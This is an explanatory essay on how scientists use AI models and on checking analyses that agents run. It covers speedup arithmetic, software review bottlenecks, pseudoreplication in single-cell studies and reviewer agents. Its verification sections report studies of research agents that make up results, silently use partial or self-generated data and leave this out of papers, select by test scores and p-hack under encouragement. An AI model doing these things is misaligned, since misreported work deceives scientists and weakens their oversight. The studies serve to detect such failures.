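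Compared with how they spend their research time, scientists use Claude more for analysis and writing and less for gathering data and developing ideas. Drafting manuscripts was the most common task in both products, at 18.6 per cent of Claude sessions and 11.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions. Scientists rarely used Claude to collect clinical or biochemical data, which takes physical work, but the share of use devoted to collecting data online could match or exceed its share of research time.

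These percentages don't measure p, because a session could be a two-minute question about a plot or an afternoon of analysis, and the counts don't show how much of the work Claude did. But the time estimates suggest how large p could become. If a scientist delegated all data analysis and nothing else, p would be 0.276, and a tenfold speedup with no checking would make research 1.33 times faster. Adding all writing and communication would raise p to 0.436 and the overall speedup to 1.65. The example of p = 0.38 lies between these two cases. To get much further, a system would have to speed up data gathering as well. If data gathering took as long as it does now, no improvement elsewhere could make research more than 1 / 0.286, or about 3.5, times faster.

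Research is also only part of a scientist's job. SciNet puts teaching, reviewing other people's work and other non-research tasks at 63.4 per cent of researchers' time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about 14.6 hours for research. At an overall speedup of 1.40, the same research takes 10.5 hours, so the scientist gains about four hours a week. Research output rises by 40 per cent only if all four hours go back into research.

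The averages also cover fields that use Claude to very different degrees. Computer scientists make up 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 per cent of Claude Code sessions and 11.9 per cent of those in the general products. Chemists and medical researchers, who spend more time in laboratories or with patients, use Claude less than their numbers would suggest. Subfields that rely heavily on computing, such as computational biology and computational neuroscience, use Claude a lot even when the wider field does not. A speedup reported by a computational biologist may therefore be a poor guide to the speedup in a laboratory.

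Anthropic also had a language model rate how well AI could do each task in principle. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), tasks in the top fifth of these ratings appeared on Claude about twice as often as their share of research time would predict, and on Claude Code four times as often. Scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks. This is consistent with people delegating the work that AI does well. But language models also produced the session labels and helped to produce the time estimates. If the models all tend to classify certain tasks as typical computer work, that could explain part of the pattern.

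In the study's survey, 528 scientists were asked which activities matter most for the results of research, which usage records can't show. They put developing ideas and hypotheses first and gathering data second, the two categories in the table that Claude users delegate least. The respondents were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, whereas computer scientists were the largest group in the session data. That difference is not the only reason for the gap, because the survey respondents themselves used AI most for analysis and writing, and less for gathering data and developing ideas, according to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

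Anthropic suggests several possible explanations, according to EconoTimes. Idea generation may happen in sessions with other labels, some scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves, and some may see AI as limited in this area. These explanations would have different consequences for p. Better models could persuade scientists who doubt the AI's ability, but they would do less to change the minds of those who enjoy developing ideas and want to keep doing it themselves.

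Most of these figures describe general assistants and a programming agent rather than orchestrating systems. In a separate sample of Claude Science sessions that Anthropic examined, ideas and hypotheses accounted for 8 per cent, almost twice the share for Claude and nearly four times that for Claude Code. Perhaps people who delegate a whole analysis also delegate more of the thinking about what to analyse. Claude Science may also attract people who were already inclined to do so, since it had been generally available for only about a month when the study period began.

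Research by OpenAI found a somewhat different pattern of use. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, because the two companies use different categories, and OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted sessions. Together, the results show that p depends on the product as well as on the scientist.

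Liao and colleagues also provide a partial measure of the work behind v. On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. If this pattern holds for longer delegated analyses, checking may take the most time on tasks where experts are hardest to replace. But the figure doesn't measure how long the follow-ups took, and it leaves out checking done outside the conversation, such as reading the cited paper or rerunning a calculation. Some follow-ups may also not be checks, such as a request for a shorter paragraph.

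In the same study, 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, and they most often cited faster completion of research tasks. This expectation is reasonable, since saving time on almost any task raises the overall rate a little, but we can't tell from it whether the increase will be 5 per cent or fivefold.

### Anthropic's output scenarios

Anthropic uses an economic model to estimate how much research output could grow under different assumptions about AI. According to the PyTorchKR summary, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities, and rises to as much as 15 or 16 times its current level if AI automates every step that doesn't involve physical work. Anthropic presents these results as scenarios, not forecasts.

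The formula above helps show how demanding those assumptions are. It is simpler than a full economic model, but under either one, doubling output from the same research hours means halving the time per project. With a tenfold speedup and no checking, scientists would have to delegate about 56 per cent of their research time. If checking took a quarter of the time saved, they would have to delegate about 74 per cent. That may be feasible for a statistician who works entirely at a computer, but it is much harder to imagine for a chemist.

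A 16-fold speedup leaves 6.25 per cent of the original time, so the overall speedup depends mostly on how long checking takes. If people spent a tenth of the time saved on checking, they would add 9.4 per cent of the original time, more than the rest of the work takes, and the speedup would fall from 16-fold to 6.4-fold. If checking took a quarter of the time saved, as in the earlier example, the speedup would be only 3.4-fold.

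Proponents of the most ambitious scenario could argue that AI would automate checking too, because checking is also a non-physical step. This position is consistent, but it requires much more than a system that can run analyses. People would have to trust the automated check enough not to repeat it, which would mean giving up a large part of their oversight. EconoTimes notes that the study raises possible concerns about reduced human oversight and about effects on researchers' careers and sense of purpose.

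Statistics and computer science are also favourable cases because they involve little physical work, so the figures of 15 or 16 can't be assumed to hold for the rest of science. Even in these two fields, researchers may not delegate every step that a scenario assumes AI can do.

Anthropic studied its own product, and it has a commercial interest in showing that scientists can get more out of Claude. The study is still worth considering because it uses records that outsiders don't have and includes several results that are less flattering to the company, such as low use for the activities that scientists consider most important. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis of private sessions, and the scenarios need evidence from finished work before anyone plans a laboratory around them.

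### Finished work in software

The best evidence on whether faster tasks lead to more finished work comes from programming, where online records show each stage. The results in this part cover only software. Developers don't have to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow, so in that respect their work should be easier to speed up than most laboratory science.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, together with data on their AI use. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones and compared how their activity changed, measured in commits (saved sets of changes to the code). Tools that complete a line of code increased commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

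Much less of this increase reached users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that software releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think releases were held back by the steps between writing code and releasing it that people still have to do. Across four major app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

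They also estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which is high when one can largely replace the other. At zero, the two must be used in fixed proportions, so extra AI work is useless without more human work. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to the fixed-proportions case.

A rough calculation shows how strong this limit is. In a standard economic model with equal weights on AI-assisted work A and human work H, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

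output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. If A then rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even if A became infinite, output would reach only 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, not an estimate from the paper, but the resulting 24 per cent increase is close to the 30 per cent increase in releases. Once AI-assisted work has nearly tripled, more of it adds almost nothing to output unless people can also do more.

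Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found an even smaller effect with a different method. They trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions, the named blocks of code that make up programs, in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has increased developers' quarterly output of code by 3.6 per cent. If developers only wrote functions and AI did its share instantly, they would produce 1 / 0.71, or 1.41 times as much in the same hours. The estimated increase is much smaller, evidently because developers do much other work or spend much of the saved time prompting and correcting the AI. The estimate covers a period with older tools, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

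### What happens when checking becomes the bottleneck

Code review is one of the human bottlenecks in many software teams. A colleague normally reads a programmer's proposed changes, called a pull request, before they are added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed one company before and after a "2x mandate", a management target for doubling output. It estimates that AI use at the level of April 2026 increased the number of pull requests per developer 1.8-fold.

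Human reviewers didn't keep up with the increase in pull requests. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, and the share with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. If these figures cover the same period as the 1.8-fold increase in pull requests per developer, the number per developer that no human reviewed rose about fivefold. A developer who previously submitted 100 pull requests, 11 of them without human review, would now submit 180, about 58 of them without human review.

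So the company largely kept up its pace by reviewing less. Skipping some human checks kept v down in the formula, which makes the speedup look better whether or not the unchecked work is sound. Late in the study period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

The available evidence on quality is mixed. The number of "reverts", in which developers undo earlier changes, rose 1.4-fold, but the number of pull requests rose more, so reverts per pull request fell. Quality may have held up, and much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, so fewer reviews could also lead to fewer reverts. The data would look the same under both explanations until the missed faults caused problems.

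When people did review AI-written changes, the reviews took longer. After the mandate, these pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues caution that developers may have used AI for more complicated changes, which would need more discussion whoever wrote them.

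A larger set of projects shows a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of those with no trace of AI, a share that hardly changed over time. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But weighting by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that it came from a small number of very active people.

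Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. At the start of that period, the researchers found no trace of AI in the pull requests, but these contributors' work was already reviewed less than others'. AI can therefore explain at most the further decline. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all types of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but changes with more routine code would also receive fewer comments per line.

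Scientific groups may face the same choice between slower work and lighter checking when a few people can produce many more analyses. They might respond differently, because a wrong result in a published paper can damage its authors' reputations for years, while a software team can often undo a bad change within minutes. But software teams also have automated tests and routinely review each change. Many laboratories do neither for their analysis code, so they may start from a worse position than the company He and colleagues studied.

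### More papers and a narrower science

Working papers and publications are closer to finished research than sessions or commits. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March 2026, in which 81 per cent had tried AI chatbots in their research but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents. Those who used the agents posted more working papers. This is weak evidence that the agents caused the difference, since researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others to use them and may have had more money, more assistants and more papers already under way.

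*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has much broader data. The study used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers used AI. On papers that experts had labelled, the model achieved an F1 score of 0.875 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. According to Physics World, the data come from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, geology and materials science, so these results concern science itself.

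Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63 per cent and reduces engagement between scientists by 22 per cent.

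The figure of 3.02 doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, because ambitious scientists with large groups may adopt AI sooner, and they would publish more than others even without it. The papers also date from 1980 to 2025. Most of that period came before language models could run an analysis, so "AI" here often means older methods, such as programs that learn to classify images. The results therefore can't show how orchestrating systems affect productivity.

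The contrast between individual scientists and science as a whole is more relevant to these systems. A scientist who wants more publications has good reason to choose questions that AI can help with, which are often those with plenty of data. If thousands do this, more of them end up working on similar problems, and a question that needs ten years of fieldwork becomes less attractive by comparison. Everyone may finish projects faster while the field studies fewer topics. A 4.63 per cent reduction in topics is modest, though, and some narrowing could be useful if it moves effort away from dead ends.

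Orchestrating systems could narrow or widen the range of topics scientists study. They may strengthen the pull towards public data, because that is the data they can reach. They also make it easier for a scientist to try an unfamiliar field or test an unlikely idea, which could widen the range. No study like that of Hao and colleagues has yet covered enough work from these systems to show which effect is stronger.

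Many social scientists seem to expect AI to help them more than it helps their field. In Anthropic's survey of them, 88 per cent rated AI's effect on their own output above 5 on a 10-point scale, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often as women*. Yet 70 per cent were more optimistic about their own productivity than about AI's effect on the social sciences as a whole. The researchers who ran the survey suspect that respondents worry about too many papers overloading peer review and competing for attention. If every scientist writes 40 per cent more papers and each paper still needs the same number of reviewers, scientists will also have 40 per cent more reviewing to do, which will take up some of the hours they saved on their own research.

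## Verifying an analysis that an agent has run

Provenance, reproducibility and validity need separate tests. Agents can make the first two much easier to establish, because they can save their code, settings and logs as they work. But a fully documented analysis that gives the same result on every run can still be wrong.

### A reproducible analysis with the wrong answer

In 2019, Mathys and colleagues published the first study of Alzheimer's disease to use single-nucleus RNA sequencing, which is similar to the single-cell method in the liver example. They analyzed about 80,000 brain cells from 48 people, half of whom showed signs of the disease. In one part of the analysis, they treated every cell as an independent observation, the same mistake as in the liver example.

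Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023), in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq by revisiting the first Alzheimer's disease dataset*, reanalysed the same processed data. The cell-by-cell test identified 14,274 genes that differed between the groups, using a threshold that should limit false positives to about 5 per cent of the list. When they instead added up the counts within each person and compared people, they found 26. The typical gene on the longer list differed by only about 12 per cent, compared with about fivefold on the shorter one.

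Mathys and colleagues combined the cell-by-cell test with a second analysis that took patients into account, and reported 1,031 genes. But Murphy and colleagues found that even this shorter list depended on how many cells of each type the study had collected, with more "disease genes" appearing in the types with more cells.

The cell-by-cell analysis has good provenance and is reproducible. Other researchers can obtain the data and know which test to run, and rerunning it gives the same genes. But the analysis is not valid, because it assumes far more independent observations than 48 people can provide.

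Murphy and colleagues exposed the problem by randomly shuffling which patients were labelled as having the disease and repeating the test, 100 times. Shuffling the labels removes any real link between genes and disease, so a sound test should find almost nothing. The cell-by-cell test still found large numbers of genes, but the patient-level test did not.

*A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) measured the size of the problem in simulated data with no real differences, where a test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. With five people in each group, a widely used program on its default settings gave false positives 56 per cent of the time with 50 cells per person, 80 per cent with 250 and 86 per cent with 500. With these settings, a researcher who collects more cells per person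 to make a result more reliable therefore raises the risk of a false positive.

The 26 genes may not be the right answer either. When Murphy and colleagues also reprocessed the raw data, removing more of the damaged cells, they found 16 genes, only two of which matched the earlier list in the same cell type. Specialists also disagree about the best test. Zimmerman and colleagues recommend mixed models, which explicitly represent the differences between individuals. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods in single-cell RNA-sequencing analysis*, found that adding up the counts for each person worked better. Both sides reject the cell-by-cell test, so an analysis can be clearly invalid even when experts disagree about the best one.

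People made all of these errors, and none of these studies tested an agent, but there is reason to expect agents to repeat them. Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, reviewed 500 recent papers and concluded that most of the 205 that compared gene activity between conditions had used unsuitable statistical methods. A language model that learned from these papers and their code will have been trained on more examples of the wrong test than of the right one.

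Researchers can still use a cell-by-cell test if they treat the results as preliminary. *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, a study of the inflammatory disorder Behçet's disease, calls its cell-by-cell results a "discovery screen". The researchers then ran a patient-level analysis and checked their main findings in two independent datasets.

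### Kinds of error and how to find them

Different errors need different checks. The table uses the liver analysis, which compares gene activity in children and adults, to illustrate the main ones.

| Error | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread source | The report cites a paper that does not exist or that found something else | Open the paper and find the passage |
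| Wrong data version | The agent downloads a new release that leaves out some donors | Compare the release number and the list of donors with the plan |
| Leakage between training and test data | A program learns to recognise children's cells, and the agent tests it on other cells from the same children | Keep each donor's cells on one side of the split, and trace the test data through the code |
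| Unsuitable test | The agent counts each cell as an independent observation | Shuffle the age labels between donors and rerun the test |
| Picking the best of many runs | The agent tries eight filtering rules and reports the one that gives the most genes | Read the full log, then repeat the chosen analysis on new data |
| Conclusion stronger than the result | A difference among six donors becomes a claim about all children | Compare each claim with the result behind it |

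An agent can also invent its results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), AI agents analysed three datasets thousands of times. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely made-up results. Others repeated published findings they had learned in training instead of analysing the data. Someone who read only the report might not notice either problem, particularly if the remembered finding was correct. Comparing the reported numbers with the code's output would reveal both.

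Agents may also change the data without saying so. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry machine learning research from an idea to a finished paper. They invented a task so that the systems could not know the answers from training: sorting sequences of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. To test for leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score about 80 or 70 per cent, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers.

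Luo and colleagues ran Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 20 times each and found no sign that either had looked at the test data during training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported three perfect scores and one of 97.5 per cent. The researchers traced the suspicious scores to runs in which the system had used only part of the data or generated its own dataset, which it did not always mention in the finished paper. In one run, Agent Laboratory logged that made-up data would allow faster prototyping, but left this out of the paper. Luo and colleagues could spot the impossible scores because they had set the ceiling themselves. In ordinary research nobody knows the ceiling, so a score of 97.5 per cent may look like a success.

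The systems made other important choices for no good reason. Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets. In 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order. A fixed record of the run would include that choice without justifying it.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems chose experiments by their final test scores, which is a mistake because some experiments score well by luck. They gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their results in training and in validation, the intermediate check that researchers use to choose between models. Then they reversed the final test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the reversal, but picked it in 49 per cent of 200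 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

Both systems date from 2025 and work on machine learning, so these rates may not apply to current models or to laboratory science. But the selection problem comes partly from the systems' design. Each gives the test scores to the component that chooses between experiments, so a better language model might still use them to choose.

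### Why cheap reruns make selective reporting worse

Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data without making any obvious mistake. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, which Bertran and colleagues describe, 29 teams received the same data on football referees and tested whether players with dark skin were more likely to get red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another "many-analysts" study, 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy, and their estimates varied widely. The teams made different but defensible decisions about which data to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

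A researcher who can choose among such analyses after seeing the results can often find a favourable one. Suppose there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If someone runs 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is usually lower than 64 per cent, but it is still well above 5 per cent. Before agents, the amount of work discouraged people from trying this many analyses. Leskovec allowed 60 hours for a person to do Biomni's sensor analysis. At that rate, 20 analyses would take 1,200 hours. At Biomni's 40 minutes each, they would take about 13 hours, most of which would not need the researcher's attention.

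Bertran and colleagues studied how much instructions can change the results. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on the referee data, a survey of American voters and METR's trial of AI-assisted programming. Some agents received neutral instructions, and others read that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Two more groups had to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis. One of these was explicitly encouraged to search as a p-hacker would, by trying different analyses until one is statistically significant.

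Agents given the strongest encouragement were more likely to declare the hypothesis supported than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The gap was largest for METR's trial, even though randomised trials usually leave less room for interpretation than surveys. A separate AI auditor rejected 57 per cent of the analyses from the most strongly encouraged group, compared with 23 per cent from the group with neutral instructions. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the auditor considered some of the analyses produced by one-sided searches sound.

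Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. This is reassuring for scientists who tell an agent what they expect to find, but *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports stronger effects. Its agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data when they had opposing prior beliefs, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The two studies gave their agents beliefs in different ways, so a brief remark about an expected result may have less influence than a personality built around it.

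Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence about whether agents search for significant results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents reanalyse a well-known dataset on minimum wages and employment. Scientists often call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. The agents' reported p-values clustered just below 0.05, mainly because the agents had tried different versions of the analysis, including different measures of employment.

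*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), by contrast, told two agents to choose the defensible analysis that best fitted the hypothesis, and their estimates hardly changed. The share of clearly negative effects rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for the other, and chance could explain both increases. But the instruction did change the first agent's verdicts, and one of the runs loosened the usual threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. Checking the numbers would not have caught this, because the change was in the conclusion drawn from them.

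Scientists can limit p-hacking by preregistering, or committing to an analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this fails when researchers use a language model as their instrument, for example to label texts, because they can run the whole study in private, revise it and then register the version that worked. Preregistration has a similar weakness in research on public data, since the data already exist, and agents make private trial runs much easier.

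Agents can rerun an analysis many times with little effort, which can also help expose selective reporting if researchers publish every run. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the unstated choices had not produced the result. A single rerun would have been less informative, because a language model's analysis may change between runs even with identical settings. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found such changes, though it tested only one task and did not let the models correct their code.

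Even thousands of runs cannot show every choice that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analysis choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' experiment did not fit the researchers' list of decisions. In one case, an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. A scientist who approves a plan covering only the listed decisions could miss the one that determines the answer.

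### How errors add up

The more statements a conclusion depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If it depends on ten, each right with the 79.4 per cent probability from the Kosmos audit, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.794¹⁰ ≈ 0.10.

For this chance to reach 90 per cent, each statement would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time. An accuracy that seems acceptable for single statements can therefore be far too low for a long argument.

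Errors are often not independent, because several statements may rely on the same dataset or code. In the extreme case where all ten statements are right or wrong together, the conclusion would hold 79.4 per cent of the time. Kosmos's real figure for such a conclusion probably lies between 10 and 79 per cent. The calculation applies only to statements that the conclusion needs, and an error elsewhere, such as a wrong date in the background section, may do no harm.

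In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead work on Co-Scientist, says that a single invented claim on page 10 of a long report can invalidate everything. The article adds that finding such errors can take a scientist with deep expertise.

### What reviewer agents catch

A reviewer agent could reduce these errors, but it may share some of the author agent's blind spots. Let h be the share of errors that both agents would make, so that the reviewer never catches them, and let c be the share of the remaining errors that it does catch. The share of errors that survives the review is

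h + (1 − h)(1 − c).

If the reviewer shares half of the author agent's errors, and so misses them, but catches 70 per cent of the rest, 65 per cent of the errors survive (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65). These rates are illustrative, not measured. If they applied to Kosmos's statements and the author agent fixed every error the reviewer caught, the error rate would fall from 20.6 to 13.4 per cent, and the chance that ten necessary statements are all correct would rise from 10 to 24 per cent.

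Adding reviewers with the same blind spots brings limited gains, because even a hundred of them would miss the shared half of the errors. The chance for ten statements would never exceed 34 per cent. To do better, the scientist needs a check that fails for different reasons, such as a comparison with an independent dataset or a review by someone who knows how the laboratory collected the samples. A reviewer based on another company's model might also help, but it may have learned statistics from many of the same papers.

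Luo and colleagues measured how many errors an AI auditor catches. They assembled 200 research projects for each of four faults: leakage, picking results after the fact, choosing unsuitable test datasets and misusing performance measures. Half of each set contained the fault, which they inserted by hand where it was too rare. The auditor used one of Google's Gemini models and had specific instructions on what to look for.

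Access to logs and code can make an invalid analysis much easier to detect. When the auditor saw only the finished paper, it caught 47 per cent of the faults and raised a false alarm on 44 per cent of the sound projects, which is little better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78 per cent of the faults, with false alarms on 30 per cent of the sound projects. Detection of leakage rose from 47 to 83 per cent. Detection of results picked after the fact rose from 32 to 67 per cent, presumably because the logs show the results that the paper leaves out.

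False alarms matter more when faults are rarer than in this experiment. If 100 out of 1,000 projects had a fault, the auditor would, at the measured rates, flag 78 of them along with 270 sound projects. Fewer than one in four warnings would be right, and someone would have to check all 348. The 78 per cent detection rate also applies only to known faults that the auditor had instructions to find, so it may be lower for errors a scientist has not thought of.

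No study has yet measured h for orchestrating systems. Bertran and colleagues' experiment shows why this is difficult. Its auditor was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models that ran the analyses. The auditor rejected 18 per cent of that model's analyses and between 26 and 48 per cent of the other models'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself. Only an independent judgment of the same analyses could distinguish between these explanations.

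Anthropic does not say in its launch announcement what share of errors Claude Science's reviewer agent catches. Stephen Francis noticed a gain in accuracy from the "replication" button, but Mackenzie does not report how large it was.

The button's name could mislead, because scientists usually use "replication" to mean repeating a study with new data. A second look at the same output should help with slips such as a number copied from the wrong column, but it is less likely to help when the model misjudged which test to use. Claude Science also lets users split a session in two and compare different approaches. This can show whether a result depends on a particular choice, but the user has to know which choice to vary. Jérôme Lecoq told Mackenzie that AI models have not yet fully learned to question data as scientists do, and that the task now is to doubt the next token, or piece of text,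 rather than predict it.

### When the agent receives good criticism

Catching an error is of little use if the author agent does not correct it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data.

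For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the language model and additional money for computing. It could search the web but could not look up the answer, because the original papers were not yet public. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the paper on tabular data 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

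The agents did the technical work well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and supplied code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Sub-agents invented or misreported a result five times, but the coordinating agent caught it each time.

However, the conclusions did not follow from the results. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents had relied on small or artificial datasets, so a failed experiment could mean either that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak to show that it was right.

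The agents' built-in AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Neither agent went back to design a better study, although both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

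The formula for surviving errors therefore needs a term, f, for the share of caught errors that the agent properly fixes. The share of errors that survives is then 1 − f(1 − h)c. With the same illustrative rates as before and f = 0.5, 82.5 per cent of errors survive, compared with 65 per cent if the agent properly fixes every error the reviewer catches.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Because the built-in reviewer rejected every draft, nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one. The researchers repeated the tabular data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same failures.

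The task was also harder than many that scientists give to orchestrating systems. The agents had to design a whole study and worked for days without guidance, whereas a scientist using Claude Science normally asks a narrower question and can step in. The results therefore apply more to handing over an entire project than to a supervised analysis of one dataset.

### Where checking is cheap

In some fields, a scientist can confirm a result without trusting the system that produced it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, the agent's reliability and earlier failed attempts don't matter. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

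Many AI-generated proofs are written in ordinary mathematical language, which takes longer to check. Thang Luong, who leads Google DeepMind's work on a proof-writing agent called Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. He wants automated checking that combines formal languages with systems that can follow less formal reasoning to become standard.

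In biology, a well-chosen experiment can settle a disagreement between analyses that more statistics might not resolve. Squair and colleagues compared gene activity in the spinal cords of injured and healthy mice, once cell by cell and once with the cells of each animal added together. The two methods picked largely different genes. The researchers then measured the activity of 19 genes that only one method had picked, directly in the tissue. They confirmed five of the six genes from the animal-level analysis but only three of the 13 from the cell-by-cell one, though 19 genes is a small sample.

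An experiment can also test an agent's suggestions without anyone following its reasoning. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. According to Google DeepMind, neither of his drugs worked in tests on living human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The test separated the promising candidates from the others, but five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert, and a drug that works on cells may still fail in patients.

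Experiments like these take considerable time and work, though less than an alternative such as pursuing a false lead for years. Google DeepMind argues that validation is becoming the bottleneck in science, because agents produce ideas and candidate solutions much faster than laboratories can test them. Robots can speed up some of the work, but cells still need time to grow. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, since the company develops such agents and based its account on interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers. It is consistent with what happened in software, where the amount of code grew much faster than human review.

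How much the testing bottleneck matters depends on how well an agent can rank its own ideas. If a laboratory can test only five candidates a month, increasing the number of suggestions from ten to 100 helps only if the best five of the 100 are better than the best five of the ten and the agent can identify them. If it can't, the laboratory will test the five that the agent describes most convincingly.

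Researchers can't check many analyses with a formal proof or a quick experiment. To test a claim about gene activity in children's livers, a researcher might need tissue from more children, which could take years to collect. Until then, the main protection against error is a person who reads the plan and the code closely enough to notice, for example, that 6,000 cells came from six people and so are not 6,000 independent samples.

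## Expert oversight of delegated analysis

To catch an error such as counting 6,000 cells from six people as 6,000 samples, a scientist has to see the choice behind it, know enough to judge that choice, have time to do so, and be able to change the outcome. Oversight is effective when all four conditions hold for the choices that could alter a conclusion. Even an expert statistician can't object to a test without knowing it was used, and a biologist who reads every line of the code may still not know why it matters that many cells come from the same donor.

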